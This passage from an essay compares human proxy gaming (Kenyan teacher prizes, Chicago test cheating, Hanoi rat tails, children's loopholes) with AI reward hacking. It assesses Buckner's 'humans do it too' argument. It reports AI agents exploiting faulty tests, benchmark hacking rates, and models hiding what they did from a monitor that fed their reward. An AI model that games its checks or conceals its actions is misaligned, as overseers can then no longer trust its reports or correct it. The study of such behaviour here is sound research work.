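People can also raise a score without breaking any rules or improving much else. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50. Prizes went to all eligible teachers in the schools with the highest or most improved average on the district's exams. Each prize, such as a suit or a tea set, was worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary.

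The designers of the prize formula had tried to prevent gaming. They gave pupils who missed the exams a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects and zero in English, so teachers had no reason to push weak pupils out of school.

By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula, mostly because more of their pupils sat the exams. Averaged over seven subjects, a pupil who stayed away counted for about 13 points, while those who took the exams averaged 38. Participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, and scores were about 1.7 points higher among those who took part. Glewwe and colleagues used a participation rate of 59 percent, so the contributions to a school's average are roughly

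more pupils taking the exams: 0.07 × (38 − 13) = 1.8 points

higher scores: 0.59 × 1.7 = 1.0 point

The dropout rate, which the penalty for missing exams was supposed to reduce, did not change. Teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to turn up for work. In interviews, 75 percent of them said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. The number of exam-preparation sessions did increase. The pupils also improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer, which suggests that they had learned techniques such as never leaving a blank.

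The charity gave its own exams in all 100 schools, with no prizes attached. In the second year, when these exams mostly required written answers, the prize schools did no better on them than the others. This fits the idea that teachers had focused on the rewarded exam, but the difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam was not statistically significant. After the programme ended, the prize schools lost their lead on the formula, but the estimates of exam scores were too imprecise to show whether pupils had kept what they learned.

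Rewarding a proxy doesn't always produce gains as narrow as those in Kenya. Glewwe and colleagues also cite a trial in India that paid teachers for higher scores. Pupils there improved on unfamiliar types of question and in subjects that earned no bonus, although test technique might explain some of this too.

### Caring about the number itself

A Chicago teacher who corrected a pupil's answer sheet knew that the pupil had learned nothing from it. The teacher was gaming the score for some other purpose, such as keeping the school open. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, *value capture*. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that provides a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to reason and choose by that version instead.

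Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier might end up pacing round the bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, or give up swimming because it doesn't add steps. This can happen without any cheating, and without anyone else offering a reward. Buckner lists many other numbers that can have this effect, including credit scores, likes on social media, grade averages and the h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers.

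Value capture and knowing gaming can look the same. A scientist who splits one study into three papers may think this is silly but need the papers for a promotion. Another may do it because they have come to see a long list of papers as what makes a good career. We could tell them apart by removing the reward, much as researchers change a model's beliefs about its grader to find out whether it is reward-seeking. The scientist who only wanted the promotion should then stop splitting studies, while the one whose values were captured should continue. The Kenyan teachers' lead on the prize formula disappeared after the prizes ended, as we would expect if they had wanted the prizes and never cared about the formula.

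Someone who games a metric knowingly can also recover more easily than someone captured by it, because they still have the original goal in mind and can notice when the metric leads away from it. A captured person may see the number rise and think all is well.

### Proxy failure in brains, institutions and machines

John and colleagues argue that all these cases, and reward hacking by AI systems, are examples of one phenomenon, which they call *proxy failure*. They begin with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents for every dead rat. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Rats without tails then appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Some residents began farming rats. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats, which were now worthless, and the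 rat population surged.

In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be people.

| Case | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Residents | Rat tails | Fewer rats |
| Schools | Government | Teachers and schools | Test scores | Knowledge and skills |
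| Addiction | The brain system that prioritises behaviour | Representations of possible actions | Dopamine signals | The person's wellbeing |
| Machine learning | The AI system's architecture | Possible strategies | The objective function (a loss or reward) | Success by ethical means |

They propose that the proxy comes under pressure to drift from the goal whenever it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy don't serve the goal. In a school, explaining fractions well raises both exam scores and knowledge. Drilling pupils to guess raises only the scores, and discussing a book that isn't on the syllabus may add only knowledge. Rewards for scores are meant to encourage good explanations, but they also encourage drilling, possibly at the expense of discussing the book.

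Regulators can rarely reward the goal directly, because they can't observe it or can't wait for it. For example, nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives an example from science, where journals would ideally know whether a finding will replicate before they accept it, but that information doesn't exist yet.

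John and colleagues use addiction as their main example of proxy failure without any intention to cheat. They describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise the dopamine signal directly, whether or not taking them does the person any good. This strengthens the connections that lead to drug use, and other activities come to seem less valuable. The representations competing inside the brain can't plan or deceive, but the dopamine signal still stops tracking value as it normally does.

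The journal published the article with 20 commentaries, several of which dispute how it identifies goals. Pernu pointed out that addiction counts as a success for the dopamine system. Nonacs made a similar objection about peacocks, whose tails John and colleagues treat as a proxy for the quality of a mate. If sons with showy tails attract more females, then choosing a showy mate serves the peahen's goal and the proxy has not failed. John and colleagues replied that whether a proxy fails depends on which regulator, agent and goal one chooses, and that there is no single correct choice.

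This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to satisfy, because an analyst who is free to choose the goal will find proxy failure almost everywhere. In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) took the wide range of commentaries as confirmation that the cases reflect the same core phenomenon. The commentaries show that people in many fields recognise the pattern, but they don't test the original article's hypothesis that proxies are more likely to fail in more complex systems, which by the article's own account still needed rigorous testing.

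Bartlett objected that the account blurs the difference between choosing an action and natural selection. People can act now because of a result they foresee, whereas natural selection can't favour a trait for a benefit that will come only later. The authors replied that they claim only a functional equivalence, meaning that both processes amplify whatever scores well. But processes that are equivalent in this sense can still raise the score in very different ways. A Hanoi resident who farmed rats had worked out what the officials would pay for, but no such reasoning takes place among the competing representations in an addict's brain.

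### Children's loopholes

The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues have studied how children deliberately game instructions. For example, a parent says, "Put the tablet down," and the child lays it on the table and keeps watching, which is what the parent said but not what the parent meant. Parents reported that their children started using such loopholes at around five or six. In experiments, children expected a loophole to get someone into less trouble than open refusal. They also expected other children to use loopholes more when those children wanted something different from what their parents wanted. Children became better at inventing their own loopholes as they got older.

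Using a loophole in this sense takes a good deal of understanding. The child has to work out what the parent meant, notice another reading that fits the same words, and see that this reading allows what the child wants. It also helps to foresee how the parent will react, since the point is to avoid both obeying and openly disobeying. A toddler who puts the tablet on the floor and keeps tapping it may have misunderstood, so the behaviour alone doesn't identify a loophole. It therefore matters that children can also predict when others will use loopholes and what will happen to those who do.

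### What holds gaming back

People who chase a score usually want other things too, and John and colleagues treat these competing aims as limits on how far anyone will pursue a proxy such as a score. For example, even a dedicated statue builder gets tired. Buckner suggests giving networks more of the signals that people respond to, such as fatigue, anxiety, praise and embarrassment, instead of a single reward. Some competing aims concern the task itself. In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues credit Ullman and Bridgers, among others, with the point that proxies are less likely to fail when people have their own motivation for an activity, as children do in play.

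Cheating in Chicago was less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to handle two different exams, and in classes where more of the pupils' scores were left out of the official results. Reputation and the risk of punishment also affect whether people game a measure. After the retests, the Chicago school system began disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff. In Kenya, the organisers disqualified a school for a year because its teachers had colluded with the exam's monitors. But concern for reputation deters people only from things that others disapprove of. Players post their exploits openly, and Kenyan parents sometimes pay for exam-preparation sessions.

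In families and small groups, a shared understanding of what requests mean helps keep people from exploiting their wording. A parent who tells a child to stop watching a tablet doesn't have to rule out every loophole, because the child knows what the parent wants and will have to live with the parent's reaction. A large institution that judges people by numbers loses some of this protection because it needs measures that strangers can read and compare. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to the goal. Browning and Veit, two other commentators, recommend using several different measures without becoming too attached to any of them. They study animal welfare, where researchers long relied on signs of stress and overlooked whether animals had good experiences.

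People can understand the intention behind a measure and still game it. The residents of Hanoi surely knew that the officials wanted fewer rats, but the officials served a colonial government that paid for each tail, and some residents evidently cared more about the payment.

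## The argument that humans do it too, premise by premise

Like the boat in the lagoon, the residents who farmed rats in Hanoi and the players who filled a town with statues found unintended ways to raise a reward. Buckner uses this similarity to answer critics who see reward hacking as evidence that networks don't learn real solutions. His argument runs roughly as follows, though he doesn't number the steps.

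1. People hack rewards when someone puts them in a badly designed environment.
2. When people do this, we blame the environment and don't conclude that they have misunderstood what they are doing.
3. We should judge people and networks by the same standard.
4. Networks that hack rewards resemble people who do so, in the respects that matter for this judgement.
5. Therefore, reward hacking doesn't show that networks fail to learn.

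Buckner calls the video-game case "directly comparable" to the boat but says little to defend the comparison, and most of the disagreement is about whether it holds.

He argues only that reward hacking, like the three other popular criticisms he discusses, is poor evidence that networks and human brains process information in fundamentally different ways. He says he isn't trying to show that the two are deeply similar or that networks are intelligent. He also sets aside whether networks can combine ideas in new ways, carry strategies over to very different tasks or tell causes from correlations.

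A critic can therefore accept everything Buckner writes about reward hacking and still rely on other evidence. Marcus, for example, cited the Breakout program's failure when the paddle moved, which is a problem of transfer. Buckner also left out language, because he thought it needed its own article or book. Much of the recent evidence on reward hacking comes from language models, so anyone who applies his argument to them is extending it.

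### An inflated picture of people

Buckner thinks critics apply a double standard because of a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. He coined the word in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), during a long dispute over whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute to others mental states such as seeing or wanting. The two sides agreed on much of the evidence. Chimpanzees had some success in responding to what another chimpanzee could see when competing with it, but largely failed in cooperative situations. Supporters counted success in competition as a form of theory of mind. Sceptics such as Povinelli required an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations.

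Yet Povinelli also accepted that people don't use this ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other. In Buckner's view, the sceptics were wrong to define a vague term by what humans can do, and they also overestimated what humans usually do. As a result, chimpanzees failed a test that people would also fail much of the time.

He also points out that an animal may have good reasons to track another's mood imperfectly. Suppose failing to notice an angry rival does an animal 100 times as much harm as running from a calm one. It should run whenever the chance that the rival is angry is greater than 1 in 101. An observer who saw it run from one calm rival after another might wrongly conclude that it can't recognise anger.

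Buckner recommends a rule from the philosopher David Hume that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. Under this rule, researchers should be equally sceptical of people and animals and test them under comparable conditions. Many experiments on theory of mind did neither. In some, children had a parent nearby but apes didn't, or people worked with other people while chimpanzees worked with another species.

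Buckner finds similar mistakes in comparisons between people and networks. Critics often point out that DeepMind's Go program played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. They also say a child can learn about an object from a single example. But a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. Buckner cites a rate of 10 to 12 images a second for human vision, which gives 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner would count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples. This seems generous, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical, but counting them as one example is clearly wrong too.

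People's accounts of their own thinking are also less reliable than they seem. In experiments on *choice blindness*, people choose one of several options, and the experimenter secretly gives them a different one. Most readily explain why they chose the option they were given, often without noticing the switch. So when Claude describes carrying the 1 but adds by another method, the mismatch alone doesn't set it apart from people.

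Buckner acknowledged in 2013 that a critic can commit anthropofabulation and still be right. The charge also doesn't fit every criticism of the boat. Expecting a learner to pursue the intended goal in every environment would be an inflated standard, because people don't do that. But expecting a player to try to finish a boat race isn't a high standard, and a child with a game controller can usually meet it.

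### Whom do we blame?

The cheating in Chicago and the rat farms in Hanoi leave little doubt that people hack rewards. It is less clear that we always respond by blaming the environment. Buckner is right that game developers don't lecture players about their lack of "genuine" rationality. But Chicago's school system began disciplinary action against some of its staff, and most of us would probably blame both the staff and the incentives.

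Still, nobody concluded that the teachers had misunderstood what a test was for. We can blame people for gaming a measure without doubting that they understand its purpose, and Buckner's argument depends only on whether we doubt that they understand.

When someone gets a high score by an unintended route, we often conclude that they haven't learned the task, though not that they couldn't learn it. For example, we wouldn't say that Bob had learned the history he memorised for his exam.

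The criticism of networks can be read as a claim about what a particular network has learned or about what networks can learn. The circling boat is good evidence that this particular agent hadn't learned to race, and the fact that people also play video games for points doesn't weaken that evidence. But it is very poor evidence that such agents can't learn to race, because circling earned more than racing did. To find out, OpenAI would have had to reward finishing and train the agent again.

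Recent experiments support Buckner's view that the environment matters a great deal. When Vaid gave single agents programming problems with a faulty test, 7 percent broke the rules to pass it. Adding one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised this to 44 percent (30 of 68 cases).

The learner matters too. Thaman compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks in the same environments. R1-Zero, the one trained by reinforcement learning, had a substantially higher rate of reward hacking. We could still blame the environment R1-Zero was trained in, but a model keeps its habits when it moves to a new environment, so someone who uses it in a better-designed one can't assume that the problem has gone away.

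### Players know what the game is for

The players who built statues in Fallout 4 knew that the game was about more than that. The boat agent was trained on its own game's score, and nothing in its training indicated that there was a race or that anyone wanted it to finish. It therefore could not choose, as a player can, to collect points instead of racing.

We believe the players understand the game because we know they can also explain it, play it normally and change their plans when the rewards change. If all we knew about someone was that they had built 10,000 statues, we couldn't tell whether they understood the game.

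Judging people and networks by the same standard therefore means looking for this further evidence in both cases. Buckner is right that the boat's circling doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. But there is no evidence that the agent understood the race, and its training gives us good reason to think it didn't.

Current language models are more like the players. They receive a written description of the task, and some of them write out a plan to get round the test. *U-Space* (2026) adds evidence from the internal activity of three language models, using 100 pairs of answers to the same tasks. In each pair, one answer does the task and the other games the stated measure of success, using one of 33 methods such as stuffing in keywords, inventing citations or addressing the judge directly. A readout of the models' activity could separate the two kinds of answer, even for methods of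 cheating that the researchers hadn't used to build the readout.

So these models represent some difference between honest and gamed answers. But the answers came from an existing collection, so the experiment didn't test whether the models represent their own cheating as it happens. And as with differences found by other probes, this one may have little effect on the models' behavior.

If a model does recognise its shortcut, reward hacking is no longer a sign that it has misunderstood the task, and the critics' charge fails for that model. But we would judge a programmer more harshly for knowingly breaking the rules to exploit a faulty test than for misunderstanding the task, because it would show that we can't rely on them. If we apply the same standard to people and models, as Buckner asks, we should have similar doubts about whether we can rely on the model.

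### Similar behaviour, different causes

A person and a network might game the same task in the same way for quite different reasons. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) give the analogy of a digital clock, which can predict exactly what a mechanical clock will show although the two work in entirely different ways.

They describe a similar problem in research that compares networks with brains. Researchers show both the same pictures and record the activity. They then calculate how much the network's activity differs between each pair of pictures, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. A high correlation is supposed to mean that the network and the brain represent the pictures similarly.

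To test this, some of the same researchers trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels, whose position gave away the category. When they placed the patches far apart for categories that evoked very different activity in a monkey's visual cortex, the network matched that activity about as well as networks trained on natural photographs without patches. It did so even though it was using a shortcut that has nothing to do with how monkeys recognise objects.

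Bowers and colleagues instead recommend controlled experiments that change one feature at a time to test a particular explanation. For reward hacking, researchers could remove the points. A player who found out that statues no longer earned experience would presumably stop building them, but the trained boat would keep circling until someone retrained it, because reward changes a policy only during training.

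Matched experiments on people and networks have so far given mixed results. Both learned simple rules before exceptions when they sorted bees and bugs, but they differed greatly in which features of a picture they could learn to use. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* found a closer match. Changing the energy of the stimulus (roughly, its strength) affected people and networks in the same way, and an explanation proposed for people also worked for the networks. However, the researchers suggest that the similarity may come from the stimulus itself, not from a mechanism that people and networks share.

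These findings don't refute Buckner's main conclusion. He only has to show that reward hacking is poor evidence of a deep difference between people and networks, which could be true even if they hack for different reasons. But the findings do count against some of his stronger remarks, such as his claim that unbiased assessments would score people similarly to networks on all four criticisms. People and networks might get similar scores for hacking and still differ in how they came to do it and what would make them stop.

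### When the test is at fault

Sometimes a learner has an ability that a test fails to reveal. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In experiments, however, babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall, and may drop their toys because of poor motor control.

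A fairer test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, named Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or adapting the materials to each. Adapting the materials changed the result of one comparison, which tested recognition of objects from small pieces of photographs. The researchers first used pieces selected for people. People's accuracy dropped suddenly when the pieces shrank below a critical size, while networks' accuracy fell gradually, which seemed to reveal a basic difference. When another team selected pieces for networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

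Giving people the limits of machines has been less successful. Buckner and Firestone both cite an experiment in which people had to choose between a network's labels for meaningless-looking images. Dujmović and colleagues reanalyzed the results and found that people agreed with the network much less than it had seemed.

Other failures look more robust. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted set of answers explained the gap, so he counts it as a real difference. The original researchers attributed it to a "fundamental inability" of networks without feedback connections. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report experiments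 on visual reasoning which suggest that feedback might not be necessary. So a real failure in the networks tested may not extend to every network of the same general kind.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. A student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the subject, and a nervous student who knows it can fail. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are quick to suspect that a model has passed like the cheating student, but rarely consider whether it has failed like the nervous one.

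One of their examples concerns sentences with nested clauses, on which people had outperformed language models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks the ability. Researchers should discount some of a model's errors too if interference inside the model sometimes hides what it can do. They should also count people's errors as evidence of limited ability if people's abilities are less perfect than linguists often assume.

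But it is easy to excuse too much. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, which language models solved less well when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which the models do badly. This defence is reasonable only if someone tests it, for instance by giving the models a tool that counts for them, because there will always be some feature of a test to blame for a failure.

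Whether a bad reward excuses a failure depends on which ability we are testing. If we want to know whether the boat agent could learn to race, a fair test would remove the score that favours circling. But if we want to know whether a coding agent will do what its user asked when the unit tests are faulty, the test has to include faulty unit tests. This second ability is very important because people often give agents imperfect checks.

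### How often, and how badly?

Even if people and networks sometimes hack for similar reasons, networks might do it far more often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Across all tasks and models, judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1 percent of their decisions. The rate ranged from 16.3 percent on one type of task to 82.5 percent on another. Adding a prompt about the validity of the solution lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points.

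Serious cheating occurred in an estimated minimum of 4 to 5 percent of Chicago classes a year. The agents' tasks were built to tempt them, whereas the teachers were giving ordinary tests and could lose their jobs, so these figures don't show that agents are ten times as dishonest as teachers. A proper comparison would give people the same tasks, shortcuts and incentives as the agents.

People and models cheat in some of the same circumstances. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that, for most models and games, hacking increased as the task got harder. In Chicago, cheating rose mainly in low-scoring classes, where it was presumably hardest to reach the required scores honestly. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Higher stakes clearly increased cheating in Chicago, but prompts meant to put the models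 under stress had only a marginal effect. This may be a real difference between models and people, or describing pressure in a prompt may just be a poor way to create it.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories from criminology to form hypotheses about when and why models hack their rewards, but doesn't claim that machines are offenders. This seems a sensible use of the comparison, because a theory about people can suggest a useful experiment on models even if it turns out not to hold for models.

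The consequences can also differ. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired when they repeat a task many times, while algorithms do not. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so a shortcut in one copy is likely to appear in all of them. A classifier that relies on a misleading cue would affect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor who relies on the same cue affects only their own patients. However, developers can correct every copy of a model at once, which nobody can do with doctors.

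### Richer rewards and better environments

Buckner proposes improving the environments in which people and networks learn, instead of blaming the learners. Game developers already do this when they patch an exploit, though he notes that fixing one can take experienced programmers dozens of attempts.

The signals he would give networks include digestion, surprise and bodily damage, as well as fatigue and embarrassment. He thinks natural selection gave people such a mixture through trial and error over millions of ancestors. He therefore expects more progress from evolutionary search, in which a program tries many combinations of bodies and signals, than from looking for one ideal learning rule.

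A small calculation shows how an extra signal could help. Suppose each lap of the lagoon earns the boat 10 points, but fatigue costs it 1 point on the first lap, 2 on the second and so on. The tenth lap gains nothing, so the most the boat can earn by circling is

9 × 10 − (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 45 points

Without fatigue, the boat could earn more just by circling for longer. With fatigue, if it only has time to circle or race, it will earn more by racing if finishing is worth 60 points, but circling is still better if finishing is worth only 40. Fatigue limits how much the boat can gain from the exploit, but the designer still has to set the right point values.

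The result that Skalse and colleagues proved about hackable proxies also applies to a sum of several signals, because the sum is just another reward and may still rank some policies wrongly. Social signals could cause a further problem. Embarrassment depends on somebody noticing, so an agent could avoid it by hiding what it did instead of behaving well. OpenAI's models hid what they did when a monitor's output became part of their reward.

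People already have all the signals on Buckner's list, and they still hack their rewards. He admits this, citing sugar and alcohol, which people consume in unhealthy amounts now that they can buy as much as they like. So we should expect a human-like mixture of signals to at best reduce reward hacking, not eliminate it.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects examples of AI systems finding unintended solutions, is similarly cautious about better environments. It reports that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, though it accepts that people may be tempted to blame the designer. It recommends testing new reward functions repeatedly and not trusting them even after extensive experiments.

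Better environments are still worth building. Giving agents read-only access to the unit tests reduced cheating without taking away a useful tool, and Vaid's result suggests that removing one badly chosen sentence can make a large difference. Summerfield and Thompson (2023) make a similar argument about vision research in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, a reply to Bowers and colleagues. They argue that researchers should keep working with deep learning but design tasks closer to the ones that biological vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions.

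### How far the comparison goes

People draw at least three different conclusions from the fact that humans take shortcuts too, and Buckner's argument supports only one of them well.

The argument that humans do it too supports the conclusion that shortcuts and reward hacking aren't unique to machines. Anyone who argues that a network can't really learn because it hacked its reward would have to say the same about Kenyan teachers and people who play video games. To show that networks can't learn real solutions, a critic needs other evidence, such as a network failing to learn the task even when the reward is right and the test is fair.

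The argument doesn't show that people and networks learn alike, and Buckner doesn't claim that it does. The comparison between the boat and the players is particularly weak evidence of this, because the players knew what they were ignoring. To show a common mechanism, researchers would need controlled experiments and agreement on what they are looking for. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argue in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that we often don't know which human functions a network should reproduce, so we can't tell which differences count as failures.

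Shortcuts in machines can be a cause for concern even if humans take them too. Buckner calls reward hacking a "characteristically human pathology", but he also thinks it makes it harder for us to keep the world liveable. Cheating by teachers is human too, and Chicago still retested its classes under conditions that prevented it. A hospital considering a pneumonia classifier likewise needs to know whether it works on the hospital's own patients, which it can't learn from the fact that doctors also take shortcuts.
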